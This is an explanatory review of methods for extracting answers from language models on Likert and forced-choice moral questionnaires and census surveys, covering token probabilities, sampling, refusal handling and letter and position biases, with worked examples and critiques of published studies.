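# How answers are extracted from language models on Likert and forced-choice moral questionnaires

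## From a questionnaire item to a score

A moral questionnaire is a list of questions or statements about right and wrong, each with a fixed set of answers. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, who tick a number or pick an option and receive a score. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know what moral views a model expresses, and others whether it can predict how people would answer.

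A language model produces probabilities over pieces of text, and then the text itself, but a questionnaire item requires a choice from a fixed set of options. The procedure that converts the model's output into one of those options is called the *extraction method*. Several are in common use, and the score can depend on which one the researcher picks.

### Items and scales

An *item* is one question or statement in a questionnaire. A *Likert item*, named after the American psychologist Rensis Likert, has answers ordered from one end of a scale to the other. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has two kinds of Likert item. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone was cruel" are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate how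 much they agree or disagree with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society", again on six points, with no neutral midpoint.

A single answer means little, so psychologists add several together. Each of the five foundations in the questionnaire (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) has six items, three from each half, and the six numbers sum to a *scale score* between 0 and 30. Two more items are used only to detect people who are not paying attention. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity. Adding the answers treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Methodologists have long argued over whether that is legitimate, since the answer options are, strictly, only ordered.

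In a *forced choice* format, the respondent must pick one of the listed options and cannot refuse or give a neutral answer. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that suit this format well. In one, a character's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the home. Action A is to agree and start preparing a room, and action B is to propose an assisted living facility nearby. Shen and colleagues had models rate each action separately, but in a forced-choice version the model would have to pick A or B and could not answer "it depends on the parents". The usual score is the number of times the respondent picked the option that stands for a given value.

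The two formats overlap, because survey researchers sometimes use "forced choice" for any agree/disagree scale without a midpoint. By that definition, the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire also counts as forced choice.

### What comes out of a language model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, it assigns probabilities to *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached. "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens with separate probabilities, although a reader would take them for the same answer. Shen and colleagues found that reading the probabilities of one form instead of the other could change the chosen option on more than half of the items.

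The software writes a reply by picking one token from the distribution, appending it to the text, and running the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that ends the reply. Each token therefore depends on the ones before it, including those the model has written.

The network's raw output is a list of scores called *logits*, one per token in the vocabulary. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit $u_i$ and divides by the total:

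$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin show how to convert logits to probabilities, using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

Programs usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, called the *log-probability*, which is −0.82 for a probability of .44. This is convenient because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. For example, if "all" has probability .44 and "the" has probability .77 after "all", the continuation "all the" has probability .44 × .77 = .34.

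The last step is to choose a token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* adjusts these probabilities by dividing every logit by a number τ before the softmax. In the toy example, τ = 0.5 raises "all" from .44 to .59, τ = 0.1 raises it to .95, and τ = 10 makes the four words nearly equally probable. On a questionnaire, greedy decoding gives one answer without showing how close the next most probable answer was. To see the spread of answers through sampling, a researcher has to ask the same question many times.

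A model's training also affects how it responds to a questionnaire. A *base model* has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It may not answer a question it is given. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity. A base model given a questionnaire item can likewise write another item.

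An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Developers generally follow this with preference alignment, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Both stages can include refusals of harmful requests among the good examples, which is one reason a model may answer a moral question with an apology instead of a number. A *reasoning model* has also had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Some of this training rewards only the form of a response. Jurafsky and Martin show a prompt that requires one of three exact phrases ("My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe"), where the check is only for the phrase, not for whether the answer is right. A "4" from a model with such training is good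 evidence that it follows formats, but weaker evidence that it would express the same view in another format.

### From the wording to the tick

*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that put opinion and value questions to models and divides the process into four stages: input, model, output and evaluation. In practice, a researcher makes about six decisions during this process.

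The researcher first decides whether to keep the item's wording as printed for people or change it to suit a model. The options can appear as full text or be labeled with letters or numbers, in the usual order or reversed, and these details alone can shift the answers. The researcher then writes the prompt around the item. Shen and colleagues used three prompts for the same questions. The plain one told the model to select the option that "best matches your beliefs" and to respond with its letter. The second added the opening of the reply, "Certainly! I would select option", so that a letter was the natural next token. The third began with a solved example, which asked which animal lives in the water (D, fish), to show the format without hinting at any value.

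After that the model runs, and the researcher maps the output to an option. Finally, the researcher aggregates the results over repeated runs and prompts for each item, and then over items to get the scale score. When two prompts or methods are used on the same items, the *mismatch rate* is the share of items on which their final answers differ. This rate doesn't capture changes in probability that leave the final answer the same, such as a shift from .1 and .9 on two options to .4 and .6, so Shen and colleagues also measured the distance between the whole distributions.

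Extraction methods differ in how they map the model's output to an answer. The *first-token method* reads the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" or "4", at the first position of the reply. The researcher discards all other tokens and rescales the label probabilities to sum to 1. The method takes little compute because one run of the model gives a full distribution, but it relies on the model beginning its reply with a label. To handle replies that would otherwise open with a phrase, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, place "My answer is" at the start of the reply and read the probabilities after it. For reasoning models, they read the first token after the reasoning.

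The probabilities of the answer labels are sometimes unavailable. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so a label outside the top 20 had no recorded probability. For some reasoning models, even those 20 are unavailable. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error message for models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The same user still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. In its *Create chat completion* reference, OpenAI says only that support for such settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

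*Sequence scoring* compares the model's probability for each complete answer, for example "A. Strongly agree" against "B. Agree". Multiplying the token probabilities would penalise answers with more tokens, so Shen and colleagues used their geometric mean, which is the inverse of the answer's *perplexity*, and rescaled the results to sum to 1 across the options. For one-token answers, this is the same as the first-token method. Sequence scoring also works with base models because it doesn't require the model to follow an instruction.

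The *sampled-text method* lets the model write its reply, usually several times, and sorts each reply into an option by searching for a letter, using a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies, or using a second language model. If *n* of *N* replies choose an option, its estimated probability is *n/N*. This method captures replies such as "My answer is (A)", which reading only the first token can miss, but small samples give coarse estimates. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. With two options, that temperature lowers the 10% to about 4%, and five samples all miss a 4% option about four times in five. At temperature 1, the chance of missing it would be 59%.

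*Restricted generation* blocks every output except the valid options. Ahnert and colleagues place the answer inside a small fixed data format and let the model fill in only an option from the list. In a variant, the model first reasons freely and then chooses an option. Every completed reply is therefore valid, and the model can refuse only if the researcher lists refusal as an option.

A *verbalised distribution* is a set of percentages over the options that the model writes as text. It looks like the output of the first-token method, but a model that writes "70%" next to an option does not necessarily assign that option a probability of .70 anywhere in its calculations.

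For an *open-ended answer*, the model writes free text without seeing the options, and a classifier then assigns the text to one of them. Ahnert and colleagues used the same model to answer and to classify. This format constrains the reply least, but the score depends most on the classifier, which has to choose an option even when the reply gives considerations on both sides.

### A worked example

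All the probabilities in this example are invented. An instruction-tuned model receives the item about cruelty and a request to rate its relevance from 0 to 5. At the first position of the reply, the six numbers have a combined probability of .35. The remaining .65 is spread over words such as "Sure" and "I".

| First token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
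| Probability | .01 | .02 | .04 | .08 | .14 | .06 | .65 |
| Rescaled to the six numbers | .03 | .06 | .11 | .23 | .40 | .17 | – |

The simplest first-token reading takes the most likely scale point, which is 4. A researcher who wants to use the whole distribution computes the mean instead, weighting each scale point by its probability and dividing by the .35 that the six numbers hold:

$$\frac{0(.01)+1(.02)+2(.04)+3(.08)+4(.14)+5(.06)}{.35} = \frac{1.20}{.35} = 3.43$$

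So far the item has two scores, 4 and 3.43, from the same run of the same model. Neither uses the .65.

When the model writes a full reply, greedy decoding starts it with "I" if that token alone has a probability above .14. The reply might then be "I would rate this a 5" or "I don't hold personal moral views", and the first-token probabilities don't show which. Under sampling at temperature 1, about 65% of replies open with a word. If all of these are refusals and the rest are plain numbers, a researcher who drops refusals again gets a mean of 3.43, within sampling error. Shen and colleagues instead counted a reply without a valid option as an equal fraction of every option. On a 0–5 scale, that pulls the item towards 2.5, and the expected mean becomes 1.20 + .65 × 2.5 = 2.83. A third researcher might give no score and report a refusal rate of 65%.

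If the other five care items behaved the same way, the care score would be 24.0 with the most likely scale point, 20.6 with the rescaled mean and about 17 with refusals spread over the options. Moderate Americans average 20.2, so the model would score well above, close to or well below their average, depending on the method. Real models often put nearly all their probability on the numbers, in which case the three scores are closer together. The amount of probability that falls outside the options is therefore worth reporting alongside any first-token score.

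### Describing a model and predicting people

Which of these figures is best depends on what the researcher wants to know, and the literature contains two different aims.

One aim is to describe the model's default answers to questions about matters such as cruelty or loyalty, when it hasn't been told to play a part. There is no answer key for these, but the researcher can check whether an answer survives changes that preserve the meaning, such as a reworded prompt or reversed options, and whether it agrees with the text a user would read. A refusal counts as a finding here, because it is how the model responds to the question. Stability alone is not enough, however. Shen and colleagues describe a hypothetical method that gives every option the same probability whatever the question, which would be perfectly robust but worthless. They therefore also tested whether the extracted values are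 associated with how the model rates concrete actions, such as taking in elderly parents.

The other aim is to predict how people answer. Ahnert and colleagues put a description of a person into the prompt, told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses, and compared the output with that person's actual survey answers. Any change that brings the output closer to those answers counts as an improvement, and an invalid reply counts as a wrong prediction. They used political questions from surveys in the United States and Germany, and no moral questionnaires. They say they want to simulate people "instead of evaluating the LLM itself", and they leave open whether their results apply to studies of the models.

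A spread of probabilities means different things depending on whether the aim is to predict people's answers or to describe one model. As a prediction, .40 on "very relevant" and .17 on "extremely relevant" is a forecast of how many people in some group will tick each box, which can be checked against a survey. As a description of one model, the spread is harder to interpret. It could be a mixture of other people's opinions, if a language model is a "superposition of perspectives" because its training text comes from so many writers, a view Ma and colleagues cite. It could also be mere uncertainty about the format. The two aims conflict most clearly over restricted generation, which rules out everything except the six numbers. This is sensible for prediction, since the people in the survey also had to tick one of the six. But when the aim is description, it removes the .65 in the invented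 example, and with it any sign that the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

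## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire: how studies turned replies into ratings

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or a related questionnaire to dozens of language models. Almost no two studies turned the replies into ratings the same way, and some of their findings about the models depend on the method used.

### The questionnaire and its relatives

Researchers report a foundation's score on the original 30-item questionnaire as either the sum or the mean (0 to 5) of the answers to its six items. A one-step change in one answer moves the mean by 0.17. Two unscored items with obvious answers check attention. Respondents should give a low relevance rating to whether someone was good at math, and they should strongly agree that "It is better to do good than to do bad."

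Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a successor, MFQ-2, in 2023. According to *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024), it responded to criticism that the original suited Western, educated populations better than others and that its single fairness foundation was too simple. MFQ-2 has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality (everyone should have the same) and proportionality (people should get what they earn). It has 36 new items and no relevance ratings. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well), and each foundation's score is again the mean of six answers.

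Unlike the original questionnaire, the MFQ-2 has a middle option, "moderately describes me". Several of its items are about the respondent's feelings, such as "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country". A model trained to say that it has no feelings might refuse such an item or rate it low for reasons unrelated to loyalty. On both questionnaires, a higher rating always raises the score, so agreement bias would raise the scores for all the foundations.

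The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues wrote in 2015, are short scenes in which somebody does something wrong, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The scenes cover the five original foundations and liberty, and some show only a breach of social convention, for comparison.

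### Fifty askings and a vote

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the original questionnaire to Google's PaLM and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Their prompt listed the six labels in words, then showed the format with an example that paired the sentence "The sky is blue" with a label such as "very relevant". Because an example can bias the model's answer towards the label it uses, they picked that label at random each time. They asked each item 50 times, always in a fresh prompt, and took the most frequent answer. They dropped Ada, one version of GPT-3, because its replies had little to do with the questions.

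The temperature was 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, so fifty identical prompts would have produced the same answer 50 times, or nearly so. Only the example label varied, and it had six possible values, so the 50 askings amount to a vote among six prompts. (The appendix describes the procedure a little differently, with six replies per item, one for each label, and an average over them.)

The answers still varied. For DaVinci2, the standard deviations on the first ten items range from 0.45 to 1.17 points. For DaVinci3, five of the ten are zero and the largest is 1.44. If these figures come from the same queries, most of the variation is due to the label on a sentence about the sky.

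Abdulhai and colleagues considered taking the mean of the model's replies but rejected it because it can give a value that no human respondent could have chosen. This reason is fair if the model represents a single respondent. But they then compared the model with the average scores of groups of people, and those averages include the minority answers that a majority vote discards.

With no political prompt, DaVinci2's scores were closest to those of the conservatives in a sample of anonymous internet users. Its differences from conservatives on the five foundations added up to 1.23 points, compared with 1.48 from moderates. A one-step change in the winning answer to a single item moves one foundation's score by 0.17. That can bring the model closer to one group and further from the other, so one or two such changes could have reversed the order.

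### One set of replies, three scores

The invented example below has one foundation with six items. The second column gives the model's probabilities for the digits at the first position of its reply, rescaled to sum to 1. The third column gives five replies sampled at temperature 1.

| Item | Digit probabilities | Five replies | Majority vote | Mean of replies | Probability-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
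| 1 | 0: .55, 2: .15, 3: .30 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0: .60, 3: .40 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1: .50, 2: .20, 4: .30 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 1: .70, 3: .30 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2: .60, 4: .30, 5: .10 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 2: .80, 3: .20 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.20 |
| Foundation score | | | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.87 |

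The difference between 1.73 and 1.87 is sampling error and would shrink with more replies, but the difference between 1.00 and the other two scores would remain. Voting makes low scores lower and high scores higher, because near either end of the scale most minority replies are closer to the middle than the winning one. If this foundation were purity, on which politically moderate Americans average 2.1, the model would score more than a point below them by vote but only about a quarter of a point below them by weighted mean.

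At temperature 0 with a fixed prompt, all five replies to an item would be the same, so their mean would equal the majority vote. At a very low temperature, the mean would still be close to the majority vote.

### Averages of many replies

Most later studies sampled replies and averaged them. Aksoy gave MFQ-2 to four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo) in eight languages, 100 times per language. The prompt offered the five options in words and told the model not to explain itself, apologise or add a disclaimer, and never to use the words "cannot", "unable", "instead", "as", "however", "it", "unfortunately" or "important". Most of these words are typical of refusals ("As an AI, I cannot…"), so the prompt came close to forcing a choice by instruction alone. Aksoy doesn't report how often the models still refused.

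Repeating a prompt a hundred times shows how consistent a model's answers to it are. Llama 3.1 scored 5.00 on care in French and 4.00 in Russian, both with a standard deviation of zero. But repetition doesn't reduce error that comes from the prompt itself, and the prompt differed between languages because Aksoy had the instructions machine-translated and then checked by native speakers. With so many near-identical replies, even tiny differences are statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini's loyalty score was 3.67 in the four languages that Aksoy counts as Western and 3.60 in the other four, with a p-value of .002. Sampling luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the translated instructions could easily have caused a difference of 0.07.

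Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, also used MFQ-2, with six open-weight models and a short prompt that could name one of 19 countries as the respondent's home. Each model answered 50 times per country. Münker concludes that the models flatten the moral differences between cultures, but it is somewhat unclear how the replies became numbers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the test for differences between countries has no result on 13 of the 36 items, including all six care items. Münker attributes this in the text to replies that hardly varied, but the reason given under the table is that there were too few valid replies. Only the first explanation would support Münker's conclusion, because missing replies provide no evidence about culture.

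Münker reports the distances between models and people as mean absolute differences, but seven of them exceed 4, the largest possible difference between two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so they can't be average gaps in scale points. They may be sums over several foundations, or the averages may include a code for invalid replies.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, documented failed replies much more fully. They had each model play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide and a retired school principal, and put all 30 items of the original questionnaire to each character ten times. The prompt explained the scale and told the model to start its response with an integer from 0 to 5 and then give its reasoning. When a reply didn't start with a digit, they tried again up to four times and accepted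 a rating anywhere in the text. Many of these replies opened with "As a …" and gave a number later, so reading only the first token would have missed the rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,924 failures among its 30,000 requests, and GPT-4.1 had four.

In a few cases, a model gave no rating for an item in any of 50 attempts. Costa and colleagues then removed the character concerned from the results for every model, which excluded nine characters in total. One was a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray, who had the highest average loyalty score of any character (4.72 out of 5). The study mainly measures how much a model's ratings differ between characters, so removing an extreme character may well lower that measure.

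They also ran the models without a character. The average model scored 4.09 on care and 1.94 on purity, and a majority vote would exaggerate a profile like this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stands out, scoring 2.00 on care (standard error 0) and 3.00 on fairness (standard error 1.00). If the standard errors were computed across items, the 1.00 could come from only two valid fairness ratings, a 2 and a 4. They don't report the number of valid ratings, so the low scores may reflect the model's morality or only its refusals.

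### Reading the digits directly

Costa and colleagues point out that sampling is a detour. If a provider reveals the digit probabilities, the researcher can compute the weighted mean $\mathbb{E}[n]$ without any sampling. The rescaled probabilities $p_n$ also give the variance of the rating:

$$\mathrm{Var}(n) = \sum_{n=0}^{5} (n-\mathbb{E}[n])^2\,p_n$$

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used this method after sampling failed. When they asked six open-weight models for a single number from 1 to 6, the Norwegian model NorMistral wrote prose and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated one digit. They then averaged the six digits, weighting each by its probability as the first token of the reply. They ended the prompt with "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:") to make a digit the natural next token. Without it, one version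 of NorMistral almost always chose "1", which happens to be the digit with the lowest token ID in its vocabulary. Other endings, such as "Tall:" ("Number:"), changed the scores but largely preserved the order of the foundations on the two models they tested.

With this method a model always gives an answer, so NorMistral now had a full set of ratings even though it had never written one. Andersen and Dichas therefore brought back the two attention items. A model passed if it rated the math item at 3 or below and its agreement that doing good is better than doing bad at 4 or above. In their human sample of 1,282 Norwegians, 92.2% passed. They required the same pass probability of the six models, and three failed.

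The replies that failed the attention check had still produced scores that looked human. Someone who answers 4 to every item scores 24 on each foundation, on a scale from 6 to 36. The Norwegian averages lie between 20.0 and 27.0, so this person would be within one standard deviation of the average on all five foundations without reading a question. But any constant answer fails the attention check, because its two items need answers from opposite halves of the scale.

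Andersen and Dichas were also the only researchers here to reverse the scale, so that 1 meant "extremely relevant" and 6 "not relevant". Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check then fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests that it was following the digits and not their meaning. (The next section covers such label bias on a larger scale.) Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B still passed, but their distance from the Norwegian average roughly halved, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. The distance measure gives less weight to differences on which people themselves vary. Telling Gemma 4 to answer as a typical Norwegian had about as large an effect, cutting its distance by 44%. Since nothing shows which direction is right, Andersen and Dichas averaged the two.

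### Comparisons that mix methods

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave the Vignettes to 21 models from six companies and used two methods. The table lists this study with the others.

| Study | Replies per item | Temperature | Item score | Replies without a rating | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | 50 | 0 | majority vote | one model dropped, otherwise unstated | no |
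| Aksoy | 100 per language | unstated | mean | unstated | no |
| Münker | 50 per country | model's default | mean | unclear | no |
| Costa and colleagues | 10 per character | unstated in the 2025 version | mean | up to four retries, then character dropped | no |
| Kirgis | 10, or token probabilities | provider's default | mean, or weighted sum of top three tokens | unstated | no |
| Andersen and Dichas | token probabilities | not needed | weighted mean | impossible | yes |

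The numbers on the scale also differ between studies. The Norwegian care average of 26.7 corresponds to 20.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 30, because each of the six answers starts at 1 instead of 0. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) had simulated chief executives rate the relevance items from 0 to 5 and the agreement items from 1 to 6. Three items of each kind add up to between 3 and 33, but the paper reports totals from 0 to 30. Its totals are 3 points too high unless the researchers subtracted a point from each agreement item, which they don't mention.

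Kirgis mixed methods because some token probabilities were out of reach. The prompt told every model to reply only with the number of an option, with an optional comment on the next line. For OpenAI's non-reasoning models and for xAI's models, Kirgis could obtain the probabilities and computed

$$E_{\text{score}} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k\,p_k$$

where $s_k$ is the scale point and $p_k$ the probability of each of the three most likely tokens. For the models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, the score is the average of ten replies.

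The formula leaves out the rescaling, so any probability outside the top three counts as a rating of 0, "not at all wrong". If a model gives .60 to "3", .25 to "4" and .10 to "2", the formula yields 3.00. Dividing that by .95, the total probability of the three tokens, yields 3.16. The error always makes behaviour look less wrong, and it affects only the models from OpenAI and xAI.

Kirgis finds that OpenAI's models rate disloyalty as less serious than other models do. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because xAI's models were scored with it too and their ratings were closer to the human ones. The formula would also make little difference for a model that puts nearly all its probability on one digit. The size of the gap between OpenAI's models and, for example, Anthropic's is still uncertain, and sampling ten replies from the OpenAI models would have settled it. Kirgis also finds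 that each company's larger models are further from human ratings than its smaller ones. This finding is more reliable because, outside OpenAI, it compares models scored in the same way.

Whether a researcher can get token probabilities depends partly on how they access the model. Kirgis, who used a survey tool that passes questions on to the providers, got none for DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4. But *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) lists DeepSeek V3 and a Llama 4 model among those for which probabilities were available. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, as Andersen and Dichas did, can read the probability of every token.

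The human-rights study uses a better-matched fallback for models without accessible probabilities, sampling ten replies at temperature 1. Replies sampled at that temperature follow the model's own probabilities, so both methods estimate the same distribution as long as the replies begin with a digit, although ten samples give a coarser estimate.

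## A census survey put to 43 models: how option letters and order shift answers

Among the studies that gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, only Andersen and Dichas's reversed the scale, and the scores changed a good deal. Researchers have tested option order and labels much more thoroughly on other surveys. The most informative test used a census questionnaire, which has no moral items, to check a method already popular for measuring opinions.

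### How the standard method works

The method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt showed one question with lettered options in Pew's order. The researchers read the first-token probability of each letter, left out the refusal option and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They compared this distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

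Their measure of similarity, which they call *alignment*, takes account of the order of the options:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of options and $\mathcal{WD}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away and gets an alignment of .67, while a model that puts it all on the fourth is three steps away and gets 0.

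By this measure, the base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. No model was close to people over 65 or to widowed people. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they repeated the analysis with the options in other orders.

### Why use a census?

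Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied almost the same procedure to 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, which covers topics such as sex, age, health insurance and income. They tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

When a model gives a surprising answer to an opinion question, it is hard to tell whether the answer reflects an unusual opinion or the question's format. Census questions leave less room for opinion. The Census Bureau also publishes the answers of about 3.2 million people, so we know precisely how human answers are distributed, and the distribution varies greatly by question. Answers about sex split almost evenly, whereas most answers are "No" when the survey asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. If a model's probabilities reflect what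 the questions mean, they should be nearly even on the first question and strongly favour "No" on the second.

The prompt describes no particular person, which would justify an even answer about sex, but hardly one about a recent birth, where "No" is the better guess for a person picked at random. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried eight other prompts on the models with public weights, including one with an instruction to answer as if living in a household in the United States, and got much the same results.

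To measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the $k$ options, they used *normalised entropy*:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options have equal shares. A split of .9 and .1 between two options gives .47. With the options in their printed order, the entropy of a base model's answers depended mostly on the model and hardly on the question. Larger models spread probability more evenly across the options, whether the question was about sex, insurance or childbirth.

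### A-bias

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the letters. They therefore asked each question with its answers in different orders while keeping the letters alphabetical, so that every answer had its turn as "A". If a model's choice depends only on the answers, it should then pick "A" on average in one case out of $k$. The excess over that share is the *A-bias*:

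$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{“A”})-\frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{“A”})$ is the average probability of "A" over all the orders. The same runs also give an *adjusted* answer, which is the average probability of each answer over all the orders.

In this invented example, a model has to agree or disagree with a moral statement.

| Options as printed | "Agree" | "Disagree" | Letter "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agree, B. Disagree | .80 | .20 | .80 |
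| A. Disagree, B. Agree | .30 | .70 | .70 |
| Average | .55 | .45 | .75 |

The A-bias is .75 − .50 = .25, and the adjusted share for "agree" is .55. A researcher who used only one order would get a perfectly repeatable result, but would report that the model agrees with the statement if it was the first order and disagrees if it was the second.

All the models had a substantial bias toward option A on the census questions. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which came close to giving the same letter every time. The bias was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

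After averaging over the option orders, the answers of base models of every size were spread almost evenly across the options, with a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. The earlier differences between small and large models had therefore come mainly from the option letters and order.

The instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question after the adjustment, so their answers depended partly on the content. But their answers were still spread more evenly across the options than the human answers, and tuning clearly brought them closer to the census only in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

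### Even answers can look like a group's opinion

A model that splits its answers evenly, whatever the question, can seem to represent a group whose own answers are close to even. For example, if a model gives .5 to "yes" and .5 to "no", its alignment is .95 with a group in which 55% of people say yes, and .60 with a group in which 90% do.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, across the US states in the census data, a model's answers were closest to those of whichever population was most evenly divided. They found the same relationship in the Pew questions and in two international surveys, the Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey. In the Pew data, the lower-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups, which Santurkar and colleagues had found to be well represented, gave answers closest to even. People over 65 and widowed people, whom they had found to be badly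 represented, were the furthest from even within their categories. Santurkar and colleagues' check with other option orders could not have revealed the problem, because evenly divided answers stay even in any order.

The explanation is convincing for base models, but less so for the liberal lean of OpenAI's tuned models. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above .99, which is far from an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and letter effects could also explain the shift towards liberal groups, but they did not test this on OpenAI's models, which they left out of the opinion surveys because of the cost. Three tuned Llama models also departed from the pattern before the adjustment.

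The same thing could happen on a moral questionnaire. A model that spread its answers evenly over the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5 would average 2.5 on every item and score 15 out of 30 on all five foundations. Moderate Americans score higher than that on care and lower on purity, so the model would seem less concerned than they are about cruelty and more concerned about purity, even though it answered both sets of questions the same way.

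### Is it the letter or the place?

In the main census experiment "A" was always printed first, so a pull towards "A" could be *label bias*, a preference for the letter, or *position bias*, a preference for the first place. Separating them requires layouts in which the letters are out of order. Two such layouts extend the invented example:

| Options as printed | "Agree" | Letter "A" | First option |
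|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agree, B. Disagree | .80 | .80 | .80 |
| A. Disagree, B. Agree | .30 | .70 | .70 |
| B. Agree, A. Disagree | .40 | .60 | .40 |
| B. Disagree, A. Agree | .70 | .70 | .30 |
| Average | .55 | .70 | .55 |

The average for "agree" is still .55. The earlier bias of .25 now splits into .20 for the letter "A" and .05 for the first position.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this kind of test on five families of base models, with 3,000 random layouts per question. Both biases were statistically significant on most questions. Label bias was more common, and position bias fell more than label bias as model size increased. They guessed that models assign extra probability to "A" because many English sentences begin with that word, and checked this by replacing the label "B" with "I", which starts even more sentences. The small models then favored "I" instead of "A".

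Next they used letters that are about equally common in written English, such as R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less frequent, but position bias grew considerably. Neutral-looking labels are therefore not enough, since a model that gets no strong cue from the letters may rely more on the order of the options.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, also concluded that labels matter more than positions, after testing 20 models on knowledge questions with correct answers. They measured the bias by how much a model's accuracy depended on the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters without moving the answers barely changed this figure (5.1), but removing the letters and having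 the model write out its chosen answer reduced it to 1.0.

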